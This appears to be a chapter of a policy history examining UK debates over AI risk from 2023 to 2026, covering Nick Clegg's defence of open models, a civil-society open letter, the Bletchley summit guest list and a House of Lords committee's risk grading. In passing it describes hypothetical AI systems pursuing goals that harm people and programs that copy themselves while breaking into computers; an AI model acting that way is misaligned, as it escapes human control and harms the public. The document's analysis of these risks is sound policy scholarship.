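This difference matters for regulation. A company that sells access to its model can watch for suspicious requests, block a customer, and repair or withdraw the model. Meta could do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. A law requiring developers to monitor users or recall a dangerous model would have been a burden for OpenAI but close to a ban on Meta's practice of releasing models for download. Tests before release would also have mattered more for Meta, because it could not repair or withdraw downloaded copies. Rules on how AI is used would mostly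 have fallen on the hospital or employer that had downloaded the model, though Meta would still have faced them in its own apps, where AI already helped to rank what people saw.

Clegg spoke openly about part of the commercial background. He told Chatham House that Meta was spending around $40 billion that year on computing capacity for AI, a figure he said he would need to check, and that it could afford to give its models away partly because selling them was not crucial to its business. Meta made its money mainly from advertising. People had downloaded versions of its Llama model about 350 million times. Rules against open release would therefore have cost Meta little in licence fees, but they would have ended a strategy it had invested heavily in and left its rivals' paid models without a comparable free competitor.

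Critics were already attacking that strategy in July 2023. Wendy Hall, co-chair of the government's AI review, compared the release of Llama 2 to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". The Irish Times reported that Clegg called this "complete hyperbole" and said companies were releasing models openly all the time. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI, which had moved away from openness, thought open release was "just not wise".

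At Chatham House, Clegg defended the open release of Llama on grounds of security and national independence. He said encryption and much of the cybersecurity industry rely on open software because outsiders can find and fix its flaws, and that Meta had submitted Llama to hackers in Las Vegas for the same purpose. He also said that no user data went back to Meta, so a government could run the model for the health service or the intelligence agencies without depending on an American company. The independence argument is strong for a country that builds no large models of its own. The comparison with encryption is less convincing, because most users of ordinary software want its flaws repaired, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the unrepaired copy.

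Meta stood to gain if ministers accepted Clegg's advice. That is a reason to check his statements, especially where listeners have to take his word, as with the quality of Meta's safety testing or the effect of AI on Facebook during an election, but it does not make them false. Anyone could investigate whether the models of 2023 could plan or whether officials were ready for deepfakes, and the answers would have been the same if a charity had raised the questions. Similarly, the comparison with moral panics explains why people might be afraid of AI but does not show that they are wrong to be.

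Both sides also had interests at stake. Clegg did not make the capture claim in these remarks, though he argued that open release was better than leaving a tiny number of Californian companies in control of the infrastructure. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, came much closer to it when he suggested that many large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open models. He also warned that the proposed regulation would stifle innovation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, Hogg reported. Hinton's case shows that a person can issue these warnings without a company's interest behind them, but it does not show what the companies hoped to gain.

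### Clegg's position after leaving Meta

Clegg continued to make much of the same argument after he left Meta at the beginning of 2025. In the spring of 2026 he was still recommending open models, which Britain could run on its own computers with no link to an American server. He said in City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* that the best of them were by then Chinese, and that he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using them. He no longer worked for a company that released models, so Meta's interest cannot explain all of his enthusiasm. But he had new interests, including a seat on the board of Nscale, a British data-centre developer that could profit if more AI ran on British soil. The New Statesman noted that he had also joined Efekta, an educational AI company.

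Clegg had also invested in a Paris laboratory that Yann LeCun was setting up to research approaches beyond language models. He expected the next advances to come from "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. He told City AM that a language model might be useful for talking to a domestic robot, but that nobody would use one to walk the robot around the house because "it would smash up the furniture".

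His views on regulation changed more. In an interview with Thought Economics about his 2025 book, he said he hoped the United States, India and Europe would agree on basic guardrails, including some for the training and transparency of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products are built). He had resisted rules of this kind, about the technology itself, in 2023. In September 2026 he told a conference in Amsterdam that the laboratories could not keep "marking [their] own homework" for another ten or twenty years. He called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though he said this did not necessarily mean tests before release, according to Constantin.

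Sunak had used the same image of homework in October 2023 to justify a state testing body, and the two men's positions were now closer than they had been at Bletchley. Sunak had talked about national security and catastrophe, while Clegg was worried about the concentration of power among a few people and an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, visible in cancelled American data centres. In 2024 he had wanted politicians to calm Mrs Miggins by telling her about the benefits of AI, but by 2026 he thought public hostility would get worse without common standards for the companies.

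Clegg had not become more worried about extinction. *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (PBS News, 2026) describes how new warnings from inside the AI industry had revived the argument over loss of control by September 2026. On 29 October the Press Association reported that Clegg had called such warnings from technology leaders "apocalyptic hyperbole". He said the idea that AI would turn into a Terminator-type robot and "zap us all" was "just nonsense" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). This was the closest he had come to calling the danger science fiction, but the Terminator was an easy target, because the official case had always concerned software, which can do harm without a robot body.

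Clegg was right that the models of 2023 had little autonomy, and language models still produce text by predicting tokens and still give false answers. But his description of them as "quite stupid" is out of date. By the end of 2026, the leading models could complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and general-purpose language models had begun to control robots, though unreliably.

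## The civil-society open letter of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say over data and AI. Like Nick Clegg, they thought the summit focused too much on distant dangers, but they also objected to the influence of companies like his employer, Meta.

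### The signatories and their complaint

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists among the unions that signed, along with international federations, the largest with 191 million members. The human rights groups included Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also signed, as did the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. Some individual signatories had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

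In the text of the letter published by the TUC, the signatories described the summit as a "closed door event" that paid too much attention to "speculation" about "remote" dangers, including existential ones. They also said that the corporations building these systems now wanted to shape the rules.

The letter then listed harms that people were already suffering. Algorithms were firing workers, and lenders were unfairly profiling loan applicants by identity or postcode. People were subject to biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition, and to predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Small businesses and artists were losing out as a few technology companies gained power.

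The signatories asked only that the communities most exposed to these harms, and a wide range of experts, have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law, regulator or budget.

The letter does not contain the phrase "science fiction". Abby Burke, Open Rights Group's policy manager, complained of a focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" in the group's press release, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, and Computer Weekly then attributed those words to the letter itself. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* applied the word "science-fictional" to the idea that AI could become sentient and enslave humanity, but the word was the reporter's and the article was about a different letter.

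### Why proof of frontier risk would not answer the letter

The words "speculation" and "remote" amount to a mild implausibility claim. The signatories did not argue for it, and their reference to "managing future risks" suggests they thought such risks existed. Most of the letter makes the displacement and capture claims.

If researchers had shown in November 2023 that a chatbot could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, the signatories would have had to stop calling the risk remote, and their complaint about the summit's priorities would have been weaker. But workers sacked by an algorithm would have been no better off, and the unions would still have been excluded from the summit. The claim of regulatory capture would have become more serious, because it matters more who writes the rules when a product is dangerous.

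The signatories also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations" for dealing with later ones, but did not explain how. Two days later, a group of summit attendees did, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). It argued that a society without the laws and institutions to handle today's problems would be underprepared for tomorrow's. Its signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, called for independent testing of AI systems at every stage, ways for people to get redress, and regulators with the power to impose sanctions.

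This argument is partly right. A regulator that can demand access to a hiring program could use much the same power on a frontier model, and a liability law could cover both. But a regulator could not learn from experience with hiring programs whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Judging that takes specialists with access to secret information, whom the government was recruiting for the Institute. So the foundations would have helped with frontier risks, but those risks would still have needed separate work.

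The letter gives no example of a company shaping a rule, and there were few rules on frontier AI at the time. Campaigners did have examples from other areas of technology law. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the government's notes to the King's Speech of 7 November described its data protection bill as "co-designed with industry, for industry". In The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), Cori Crider, director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, said lobbyists were "working overtime to water down" a bill on competition in digital markets. By mid-November ministers were amending that bill, and Connected by Data thought they had given in to some of the large companies' requests.

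These examples support the letter's concern about corporate power, but they are weak evidence for the capture claim as it applies to Bletchley, because companies' ordinary lobbying on data and competition law did not depend on fear of extinction. They also complicate the displacement claim. If ministers were weakening data rights to promote economic growth, they might well have done so without a summit on frontier AI.

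### How the signatories differed from Clegg

Although the letter did not ask for regulation, many of its signatories wanted a good deal of it. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned Sunak not to be led by "speculative discourses" on existential threats, and said the organisation had been campaigning for a European Union law on AI that protected human rights. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also signed the letter, and its *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on the government to halt and roll back mass surveillance. The AI Now Institute signed both the letter and the attendees' communique, which asked for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures".

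Clegg had recommended regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The harms in the letter mostly come from uses, such as dismissing workers and predicting crime, so the two sides were closer on this point than they might have expected. But the communique went further, because testing systems throughout their development would put duties on the companies that build them, including Meta.

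Clegg and Mozilla, one of the letter's signatories, both supported open models. Scientific American reported that Mozilla published a separate letter in favour of openness in AI the day after the first appeared, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it.

Ministers could have largely satisfied Clegg by talking less about catastrophe and more about the benefits of AI. That would have done little for the TUC, which wanted workers' representatives involved in decisions about AI at work. If the government later dropped its language about existential risk without involving those representatives or passing laws to protect workers, it did not meet the demands of critics like the TUC.

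### The AI Fringe and the rival summit

The AI Fringe was a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library. According to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023), the organisers ran it independently of the government and wanted to include groups often left out of debates about AI. The Fringe was meant to broaden the discussion beyond the official summit, which was closed to the public and concentrated on frontier models.

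It was not a protest, however, and its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. Michelle Donelan spoke at the opening, and Clegg took part the next day.

Campaigners held a more hostile event, the People's AI Summit, on the same day as the letter. The Citizens, the non-profit journalism organisation that led it, demanded stronger regulation, competition policy to break up monopolies, oversight to prevent discrimination, and urgent action by the platforms against election disinformation. Sam Grant of Liberty said people in power tended to be "fixated on speculation about the future of AI". Crider wanted Sunak to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots" and pass the digital markets bill intact. Gale Anne Hurd, who worked with James Cameron on the original idea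 for *The Terminator*, also supported the campaigners. She said she had been concerned about advanced AI since 1982, and asked for safety guardrails with meaningful enforcement.

On 31 October, the AI and Society Forum met elsewhere in London. Coldicutt (2023) had announced it in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, arguing that AI safety was mainly a matter of "power and influence" too often treated as a technical puzzle. At one workshop, the organisers asked participants to design an alternative summit. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) records that they started with twelve challenges identified by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, including bias, privacy and existential risk. They found the list too concerned with things and added their own subjects. When they voted, all five winning themes came from these additions: people power, equity, democracy,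 regulatory capture and economic growth. Existential risk was not among them, but neither were bias and privacy. This self-selected group was mainly concerned with who held power over AI.

In early 2024, the AI Fringe partners published their conclusions, with separate chapters for academics, civil society, industry and members of the public. The civil-society groups wanted an Act of Parliament letting regulators obtain information about AI systems and enforce their own decisions. They also proposed a bill on AI at work. They thought the Institute's focus on advanced AI was "too narrow" because it left out many of the systems that public bodies and employers were already using.

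The industry chapter was less demanding. It favoured rules suited to each field, developed by the government in "close partnership with industry", a phrase that would worry anyone concerned about capture. But its contributors also made the displacement claim, complaining that talk of exceptional future scenarios was drawing attention away from AI's effects on daily life. Some companies evidently saw talk of catastrophe as an obstacle to selling and using AI, which counts against a simple version of the capture claim in which such talk benefits the whole industry.

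Connected by Data also brought eleven members of the public to the Fringe as a People's Panel. Over four days they attended sessions, questioned experts and tried out generative AI. Their seven recommendations included a global governing body for AI, a role for citizens in decisions, and retraining partly funded by employers. They also suggested that AI systems have a record of their activity, like an aircraft's black box, that investigators could examine after something went wrong. They wanted binding law, and one member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

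A facilitator reported that a number of the participants left less afraid of AI and more positive about it. Their experience suggests that people can learn about the risks without becoming as frightened as Clegg's Mrs Miggins, and that those who feel reassured may still want strict rules. But eleven people is a very small sample, and the AI Fringe partners acknowledged that no single group could speak for the whole public.

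### The guest list and Mian's reply

The dispute about who could attend began before the letter. In early October, Clifford said attendance would be limited to about 100 people because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). On 23 October, Byline Times (2023) complained that the government would not tell the public who was coming.

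The UK government said it had consulted widely in other ways. In its summary of this work, it counted 24 events before the summit, most of them attended by ministers, and said participants had raised bias, disinformation and job losses. Its six main partners, none of which represented workers, were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade body techUK and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs.

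On 8 November the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for AI, at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that press reports had contrasted civil-society groups concerned with present-day risks with companies and technical organisations concerned with existential ones, and that this dichotomy was "massively oversold". He said the published list of civil-society guests did not consist of organisations interested in only one kind of risk, and that the companies did a lot of work on bias and transparency.

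The list supports his point about the range of interests. The UK government named 46 bodies under "academia and civil society". They included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction that Sunak quoted in his October speech, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. At least two of the letter's signatories, AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation, were also on the list. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on societal harms, had also endorsed the People's AI Summit. On the second day, Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, told government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

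The attendees' communique also supports Mian. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed it alongside AI Now, so an organisation can evidently worry about catastrophe and still want governments to act on discrimination.

But the list supports the letter on exclusion, which was what Butler had asked about. It includes the technology industry's trade body but not the TUC or any trade union, and it omits Amnesty, Liberty, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Most of the 46 organisations were universities, research institutes and learned societies, and one, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was a public funding body that Clifford chaired. Even the critics who attended wrote in the communique that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil-society groups working on AI.

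The campaigners overstated their case in places. They had said that large technology companies dominated the summit, but UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies, fewer than the 46 from academia and civil society. These numbers do not show who had most influence, especially as the companies had a separate session with Sunak on testing. The letter itself accurately described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited".

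A small meeting has to leave most people out, but this one had room for one or two union officials. They would have had little to add on biological weapons, but they had direct knowledge of AI's effects at work that few of the other guests could match.

### The demonstration on social class

Clifford's best evidence that the summit had taken bias seriously was the demonstration of a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working-class. He told Butler that the demonstration contradicted reports that the organisers had excluded the subject.

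The AI Safety Institute (2024) later described the experiment in a paper on its testing methods. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities. They had a language model act as each teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommend a career. They then changed each teenager's sex or their parents' occupations and checked whether the recommendation changed.

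In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose careers advice because the choice of career could affect a person's earnings.

This striking result concerns the kind of unfairness that the letter's signatories cared about. It is only one example, and the AI Safety Institute said its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust research. The demonstrations do show that the Institute's researchers were studying bias from the start, which counts against a strong version of the displacement claim.

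The signatories, however, had complained that the summit was "overly focused" on remote risks, which could be true even though one session covered bias. Their examples also mostly involved AI other than frontier models. The software that dismisses a worker or directs police patrols is often specialised and far less advanced, and the Institute had no plans to test it. The civil-society groups at the AI Fringe feared that the Institute would examine models only in the laboratory, when many risks appear only once a hospital or a government office starts to use them.

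Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he considered bias a safety risk. Later in the hearing he said that governments still disagreed about whether it should count as one, and that it was a matter of "semantics" whether the careers result was a safety question. The distinction mattered because the government was leaving harms outside safety to existing regulators. When Greg Clark asked Mian where the directions to those regulators were, Mian said the government was not certain it needed to issue any.

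## Commentators and the House of Lords inquiry, 2023 to 2024

The organisations behind the open letter had complained of "speculation" but had not called the Bletchley summit science fiction. Other critics did, some writing for Conservative readers and some for socialists. Meanwhile, a House of Lords committee was taking evidence on how seriously to treat the same dangers, and its chair also used the label when the committee reported in February 2024.

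### Sarah Kuszynski's article

On 3 November 2023, the day after the summit closed, Sarah Kuszynski wrote in ConservativeHome, a news and comment site for Conservative supporters, that the event had dropped "real-world concerns in favour of sci-fi narratives".

She argued that AI was nowhere near human intelligence, let alone superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), so talk of "god-like" AI belonged to science fiction. She also argued that systems that might threaten humanity were hard to evaluate, and wanted to leave them to philosophers. She wanted policymakers to deal with unemployment and inequality, which she thought the focus on frontier AI had drawn attention away from. She feared that governments would now regulate AI as an "omnipotent monolith". Britain, she thought, could instead have promoted its own system, in which existing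 regulators control AI in their own sectors.

Kuszynski was right about the technology of 2023, and the summit's roundtable on loss of control took a similar view of existing models. But she defined frontier AI as "powerful AI systems that could have potentially disastrous consequences for humanity", whereas the government's use of the term included models already available to the public. Her definition makes a meeting about the successors to ChatGPT sound like a meeting about machines that could destroy humanity.

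She also conceded that people were already misusing AI for misinformation and cyber-attacks, and that it might help someone make biological weapons. As evidence she cited the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and a warning from the head of Anthropic that this could happen within two years. The summit's roundtable on misuse had two subjects, biological security and cyber security, so Kuszynski was dismissing as science fiction a meeting that had discussed dangers she accepted. Her objection properly applies to loss of control, the subject of one of the eight roundtables, and to some of Sunak's public remarks.

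Her argument about evaluation has a similar weakness. The risk of a chatbot helping a would-be bioterrorist was also hard to evaluate, because nobody in 2023 had properly measured how much it would help, but she did not propose leaving that risk to philosophers. The government had set up the Institute largely to make such risks easier to evaluate.

Kuszynski was right that the summit had neglected jobs, which had no roundtable of their own. But unemployment was a poor example of an existing harm, because her main evidence was a forecast by Goldman Sachs that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. She then argued that the car had destroyed the carriage trade but created more work than it removed, and that 60% of workers were in jobs that had not existed in 1940. If AI follows that pattern, the harm she wanted the summit to focus on will be painful but temporary.

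Her fear about regulation had little basis in British policy. Sunak had said the week before the summit that he was in no hurry to legislate, and his government kept the sector-by-sector system she admired.

### Critics on the left and in universities

Kevin Crane (2023), writing on the socialist website Counterfire just before the summit, called Sunak's statements on AI a mixture of industry hype and "wide-eyed science-fiction doom-mongering". He thought the prime minister had fallen for a marketing fad. Crane took the threat to jobs seriously but expected nothing from a Conservative government. He pointed out that Hollywood's screenwriters had protected their work that year by striking. He also accused ministers of warning about self-aware machines while ignoring the energy and water that AI consumes.

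The first day's roundtables did leave out the environment, but the government's case did not depend on machines being self-aware. A week later, Clifford told MPs that self-awareness made no difference to the harm a machine could do.

Crane also thought language models might not improve much more, partly because they were learning from text written by other models, including its errors. He was wrong, since the models of 2024 were much better at mathematics and reasoning, and those of 2026 are better still. He was confident that the dangers were fictional partly because he expected progress to stall, but his complaint about energy didn't depend on that and becomes stronger if the industry keeps growing.

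Academic critics focused more on the companies. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters said it was in the interests of leading developers to "mystify non-specialists". She argued that exaggerating the abilities and dangers of their products could keep them "in the driver's seat" when governments made decisions. She considered misinformation the biggest current threat from AI, but thought it even more dangerous for companies with such obvious interests to pretend that only they could protect the public.

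This is the capture claim, which could be true even if the dangers are real. Masters identified a motive but gave no example of a decision the companies had influenced. Other companies had a motive to play the dangers down, and Meta, which stood to lose from rules on open models, did so.

Her colleague Mercedes Bunz disputed Sunak's argument that it is hard to regulate something you do not fully understand. She observed that the state was already trying out AI on citizens in policing, welfare benefits and social housing, often with little transparency. If ministers did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it, they had reason to be careful about using it. This is a good point, though Sunak was talking about frontier models and much of the software she had in mind was simpler. But Raquel Iniesta, a King's researcher who works on statistical learning in medicine, thought the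 summit had exceeded expectations and raised most of the real issues.

Founders of AI companies made the charge too, though not always about Britain. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023) quotes him calling debates about AI and human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". That was in June, nine days after Sunak announced the summit, but Gomez was speaking about the debate in general. A year later, Deschamps's *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* reported that he still doubted such scenarios would arise, even if AI surpassed human abilities.

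Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, criticised the British government. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes her evidence from October 2023 that ministers had "pivoted" to "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought they were neglecting skills, industry's adoption of AI, and support for the sectors it would disrupt. Her warning about Llama 2 had shown that she did not regard the dangers as fictional. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, told the same inquiry that the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk shaped largely by big technology firms.

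### Ciaran Martin and Calum Chace in the summit's defence

Ciaran Martin, the former cyber-security chief, thought most of the criticism missed the point. Writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, he divided the people at Bletchley into three camps.

The first camp was preoccupied with the risk of extinction. Its leading voice was Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that people had deliberately set out to build something cleverer than themselves and looked likely to succeed. Martin noted that critics had begun to call this camp "doomers". The second camp, the optimists, were very positive about the technology and saw few serious downsides. Meta had brought two of them, Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg. Martin put himself in the third camp, the "securo-pragmatists", who think AI creates many separate problems, some serious, that governments can manage. In his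 view, protecting workers from automation has almost nothing in common with keeping military AI under human control, so there is "no single such thing as AI safety".

Kuszynski's list of real risks was close to Martin's, but they reached opposite verdicts on the summit. One reason is that Martin attended the first day. He wrote that doomerism dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all", which is hard to reconcile with her account of a summit devoted to the apocalypse. He also argued that the alternative "was not a better summit" but no meeting at all. Nobody had held such a meeting when engineers were designing the internet, and he thought the public was still suffering cyber-attacks and other online harm as a result.

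Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, praised the summit's attention to existential risk, which others criticised. Political leaders had talked publicly about the subject for the first time, and he thought this would be the summit's lasting legacy. He had reservations about the attendance, since few heads of government had come, and about the British safety institute, which he expected to matter less than the new American one because most leading developers were American.

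Chace called it "complacent and absurd" to treat the safety of a future superintelligence as trivial. He thought it even sillier to claim that technology executives talked about extinction to distract from the harm they were already doing. He offered no evidence against that claim, and a few paragraphs later he acknowledged a "genuine danger of regulatory capture". The two positions are compatible, because an executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still benefit from the rules meant to prevent it.

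Chace also accepted the comparison with fiction. He wrote that the future "foretold by science fiction was hurtling towards us" and that most people had not been paying attention. Kuszynski thought the resemblance discredited the fear and Chace thought the novelists had been early, but a danger's appearance in novels is not evidence for or against it.

### How the Lords committee graded the risks

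The Lords committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, began its inquiry in July 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, advised the committee. The members concentrated on large language models and asked what was likely to happen over the next three years.

The committee took its measure of severity from the National Risk Register, in which the government grades threats such as floods and terrorist attacks. The register has five levels, and the highest, "catastrophic", applies to events that cause more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The WannaCry cyber-attack of 2017, which affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, falls in the second-lowest level by cost. The committee treated existential risk, a global threat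 to human life, as a separate category above the scale.

| Type of risk | Scale | Examples | The committee's forecast in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Up to about 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds | Cyber-attacks, terrorism, child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate dangers of the next three years |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | Release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, failure of power or water systems | Not likely within three years, but possible |
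| Existential | A global threat to human life | People hand control to AI systems, or the systems pursue goals that harm people | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee expected that models would at first make existing crimes easier and cheaper. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, told members that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million. He thought someone could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had confirmed that criminals were already making realistic images of child abuse with software they could run offline, where nobody could detect it.

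The evidence on catastrophic risk was more alarming than the "sci-fi" headlines suggested. The committee cited research in which language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. The committee also described future programs that might improve and partly copy themselves while breaking into computers across the internet. It counted this among the most plausible routes to catastrophe, though many readers would call it science fiction, and noted that no such program yet existed.

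The committee worried most about the lack of warning. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that scientists knew what signs to look for before a pandemic but had no agreed equivalent for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted the Institute to publish warning signs immediately. Russell doubted that testing alone would be enough. He said developers were adding safety to finished systems instead of designing them to be safe from the start. He contrasted developers with the nuclear industry, which has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is.

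The committee had less evidence on existential risk. Phil Blunsom, Cohere's chief scientist, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell said such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a machine would need to do to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that solving this would take more than twenty years. Surveys gave different estimates of when AI would match people. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require.

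The members concluded from this evidence that there was a "remote chance" of an existential disaster. The evidence clearly supports their three-year forecast, since no system capable of causing such a disaster existed. The ten-year forecast is less secure, because one of the main witnesses had declined to rule out a breakthrough well within twenty years. In their summary, the members went further and called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", without saying whose concerns they meant or how much concern would have been reasonable.

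The word "existential" also covers fewer disasters than it seems to. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be "catastrophic" on the committee's scale rather than existential. Most of the disasters that the government discussed at Bletchley would also be catastrophic, a category that the committee said deserved immediate attention.

When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger complained that only seven of its 259 paragraphs were about existential risk. The committee had written that it hoped concern would decline as understanding grew, but he was "not happy to rely on hope". He compared precautions against a very unlikely disaster to fire insurance. His paragraph count proves little, since the committee had chosen to look only three years ahead. The insurance comparison is harder to answer, because it applies to any small risk of irreversible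 harm, and the committee had accepted that this risk was not zero.

### What the committee said about the government's priorities

The committee concluded that the government was "not striking the right balance between innovation and risk" and that its attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It cited ministers' decisions in 2023 as evidence. They disbanded the AI Council, which advised on the industry's growth, in July, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, its original work on British capabilities returned to officials in the department.

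Former heads of both disbanded groups had signed the open letter in October. The closures are better evidence for the displacement claim than anything in the letter, because they show the government giving up sources of advice on wider questions while it built a body for frontier risk. But they are not conclusive. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said he had wanted more agile ways of getting advice and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. The ethics centre also continued without its board and was running a £400,000 competition to reduce bias in AI. The Institute received £100 million, though the government was also paying for university research and for schemes to help businesses adopt AI.

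McLean told the committee that the government's work had remained balanced and only its rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, defended putting security first, saying that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the government had to address it before it could really think about the opportunities. Camrose suggested that the choice between safety and innovation might be a "false dichotomy", but he admitted that the tone had veered between the two and said he hoped to give them equal emphasis in future.

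The committee proposed different remedies from the trade unions and human rights groups. It did want faster action on bias and wanted ethicists and social scientists among the Institute's advisers, but its main concern was commercial. It feared that Britain would come to depend on a few foreign companies, and it called for more computing power, better skills and support for businesses founded by university researchers. It also thought unemployment on the scale Kuszynski had feared was not plausible in the near future.

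Several witnesses had told the committee that talk of existential risk was a distraction. The committee cited a solicitor at a London law firm, a small company, and Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm with large investments in AI. It remarked that some organisations might gain from emphasising risk and others from downplaying it.

The committee was also tougher on developers than ministers were. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve". Testing was the central part of the frontier-risk agenda, so the report is hard to cite as proof that the agenda was science fiction.

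### Stowell's warning and the government's reply

When the report came out on 2 February 2024, Stowell put its message more bluntly than the members had. According to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024), she said the government should concentrate on problems such as cyber-attacks and child abuse images and "not become distracted by sci-fi end-of-the world scenarios". She warned that "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse" from some technology firms could lead ministers to shut out open-source developers and smaller companies. Her remarks combined the displacement and capture claims with a mild implausibility claim, that the risks were "far-off and improbable".

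She repeated the charge the next month in a debate on a private member's bill to create an AI regulator. Stowell (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, told peers that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had led to too narrow a view of AI safety. In the same speech she called for proper safety tests for the riskiest models.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rejected the criticism on the day the report appeared. "We do not accept this", a spokesperson said, adding that Britain could benefit from AI only by dealing with the risks "of today and tomorrow". The department also said it had spent more on safety research than any other government, which did not address the committee's concern that it was too preoccupied with safety.

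Michelle Donelan (2024) argued in her full reply in April that her policy was already balanced. She cited more than £3.5 billion of investment in AI over the previous decade, including £1.5 billion for computing and £100 million for the AI Safety Institute. The Institute's share was therefore less than 3%. But she was comparing ten years of spending on the whole field with a body that was five months old, and the committee had complained about ministers' recent focus.

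Donelan said the government took its responsibility for reducing risks, including catastrophic ones, "very seriously". In her section on risk, she did not say whether she agreed that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated or promise to publish the warning signs the committee wanted. Loss of control was still among the Institute's first priorities for testing. She accepted that binding rules for the most capable models would eventually be needed, but would not "rush to regulate" before the government understood the risks better.

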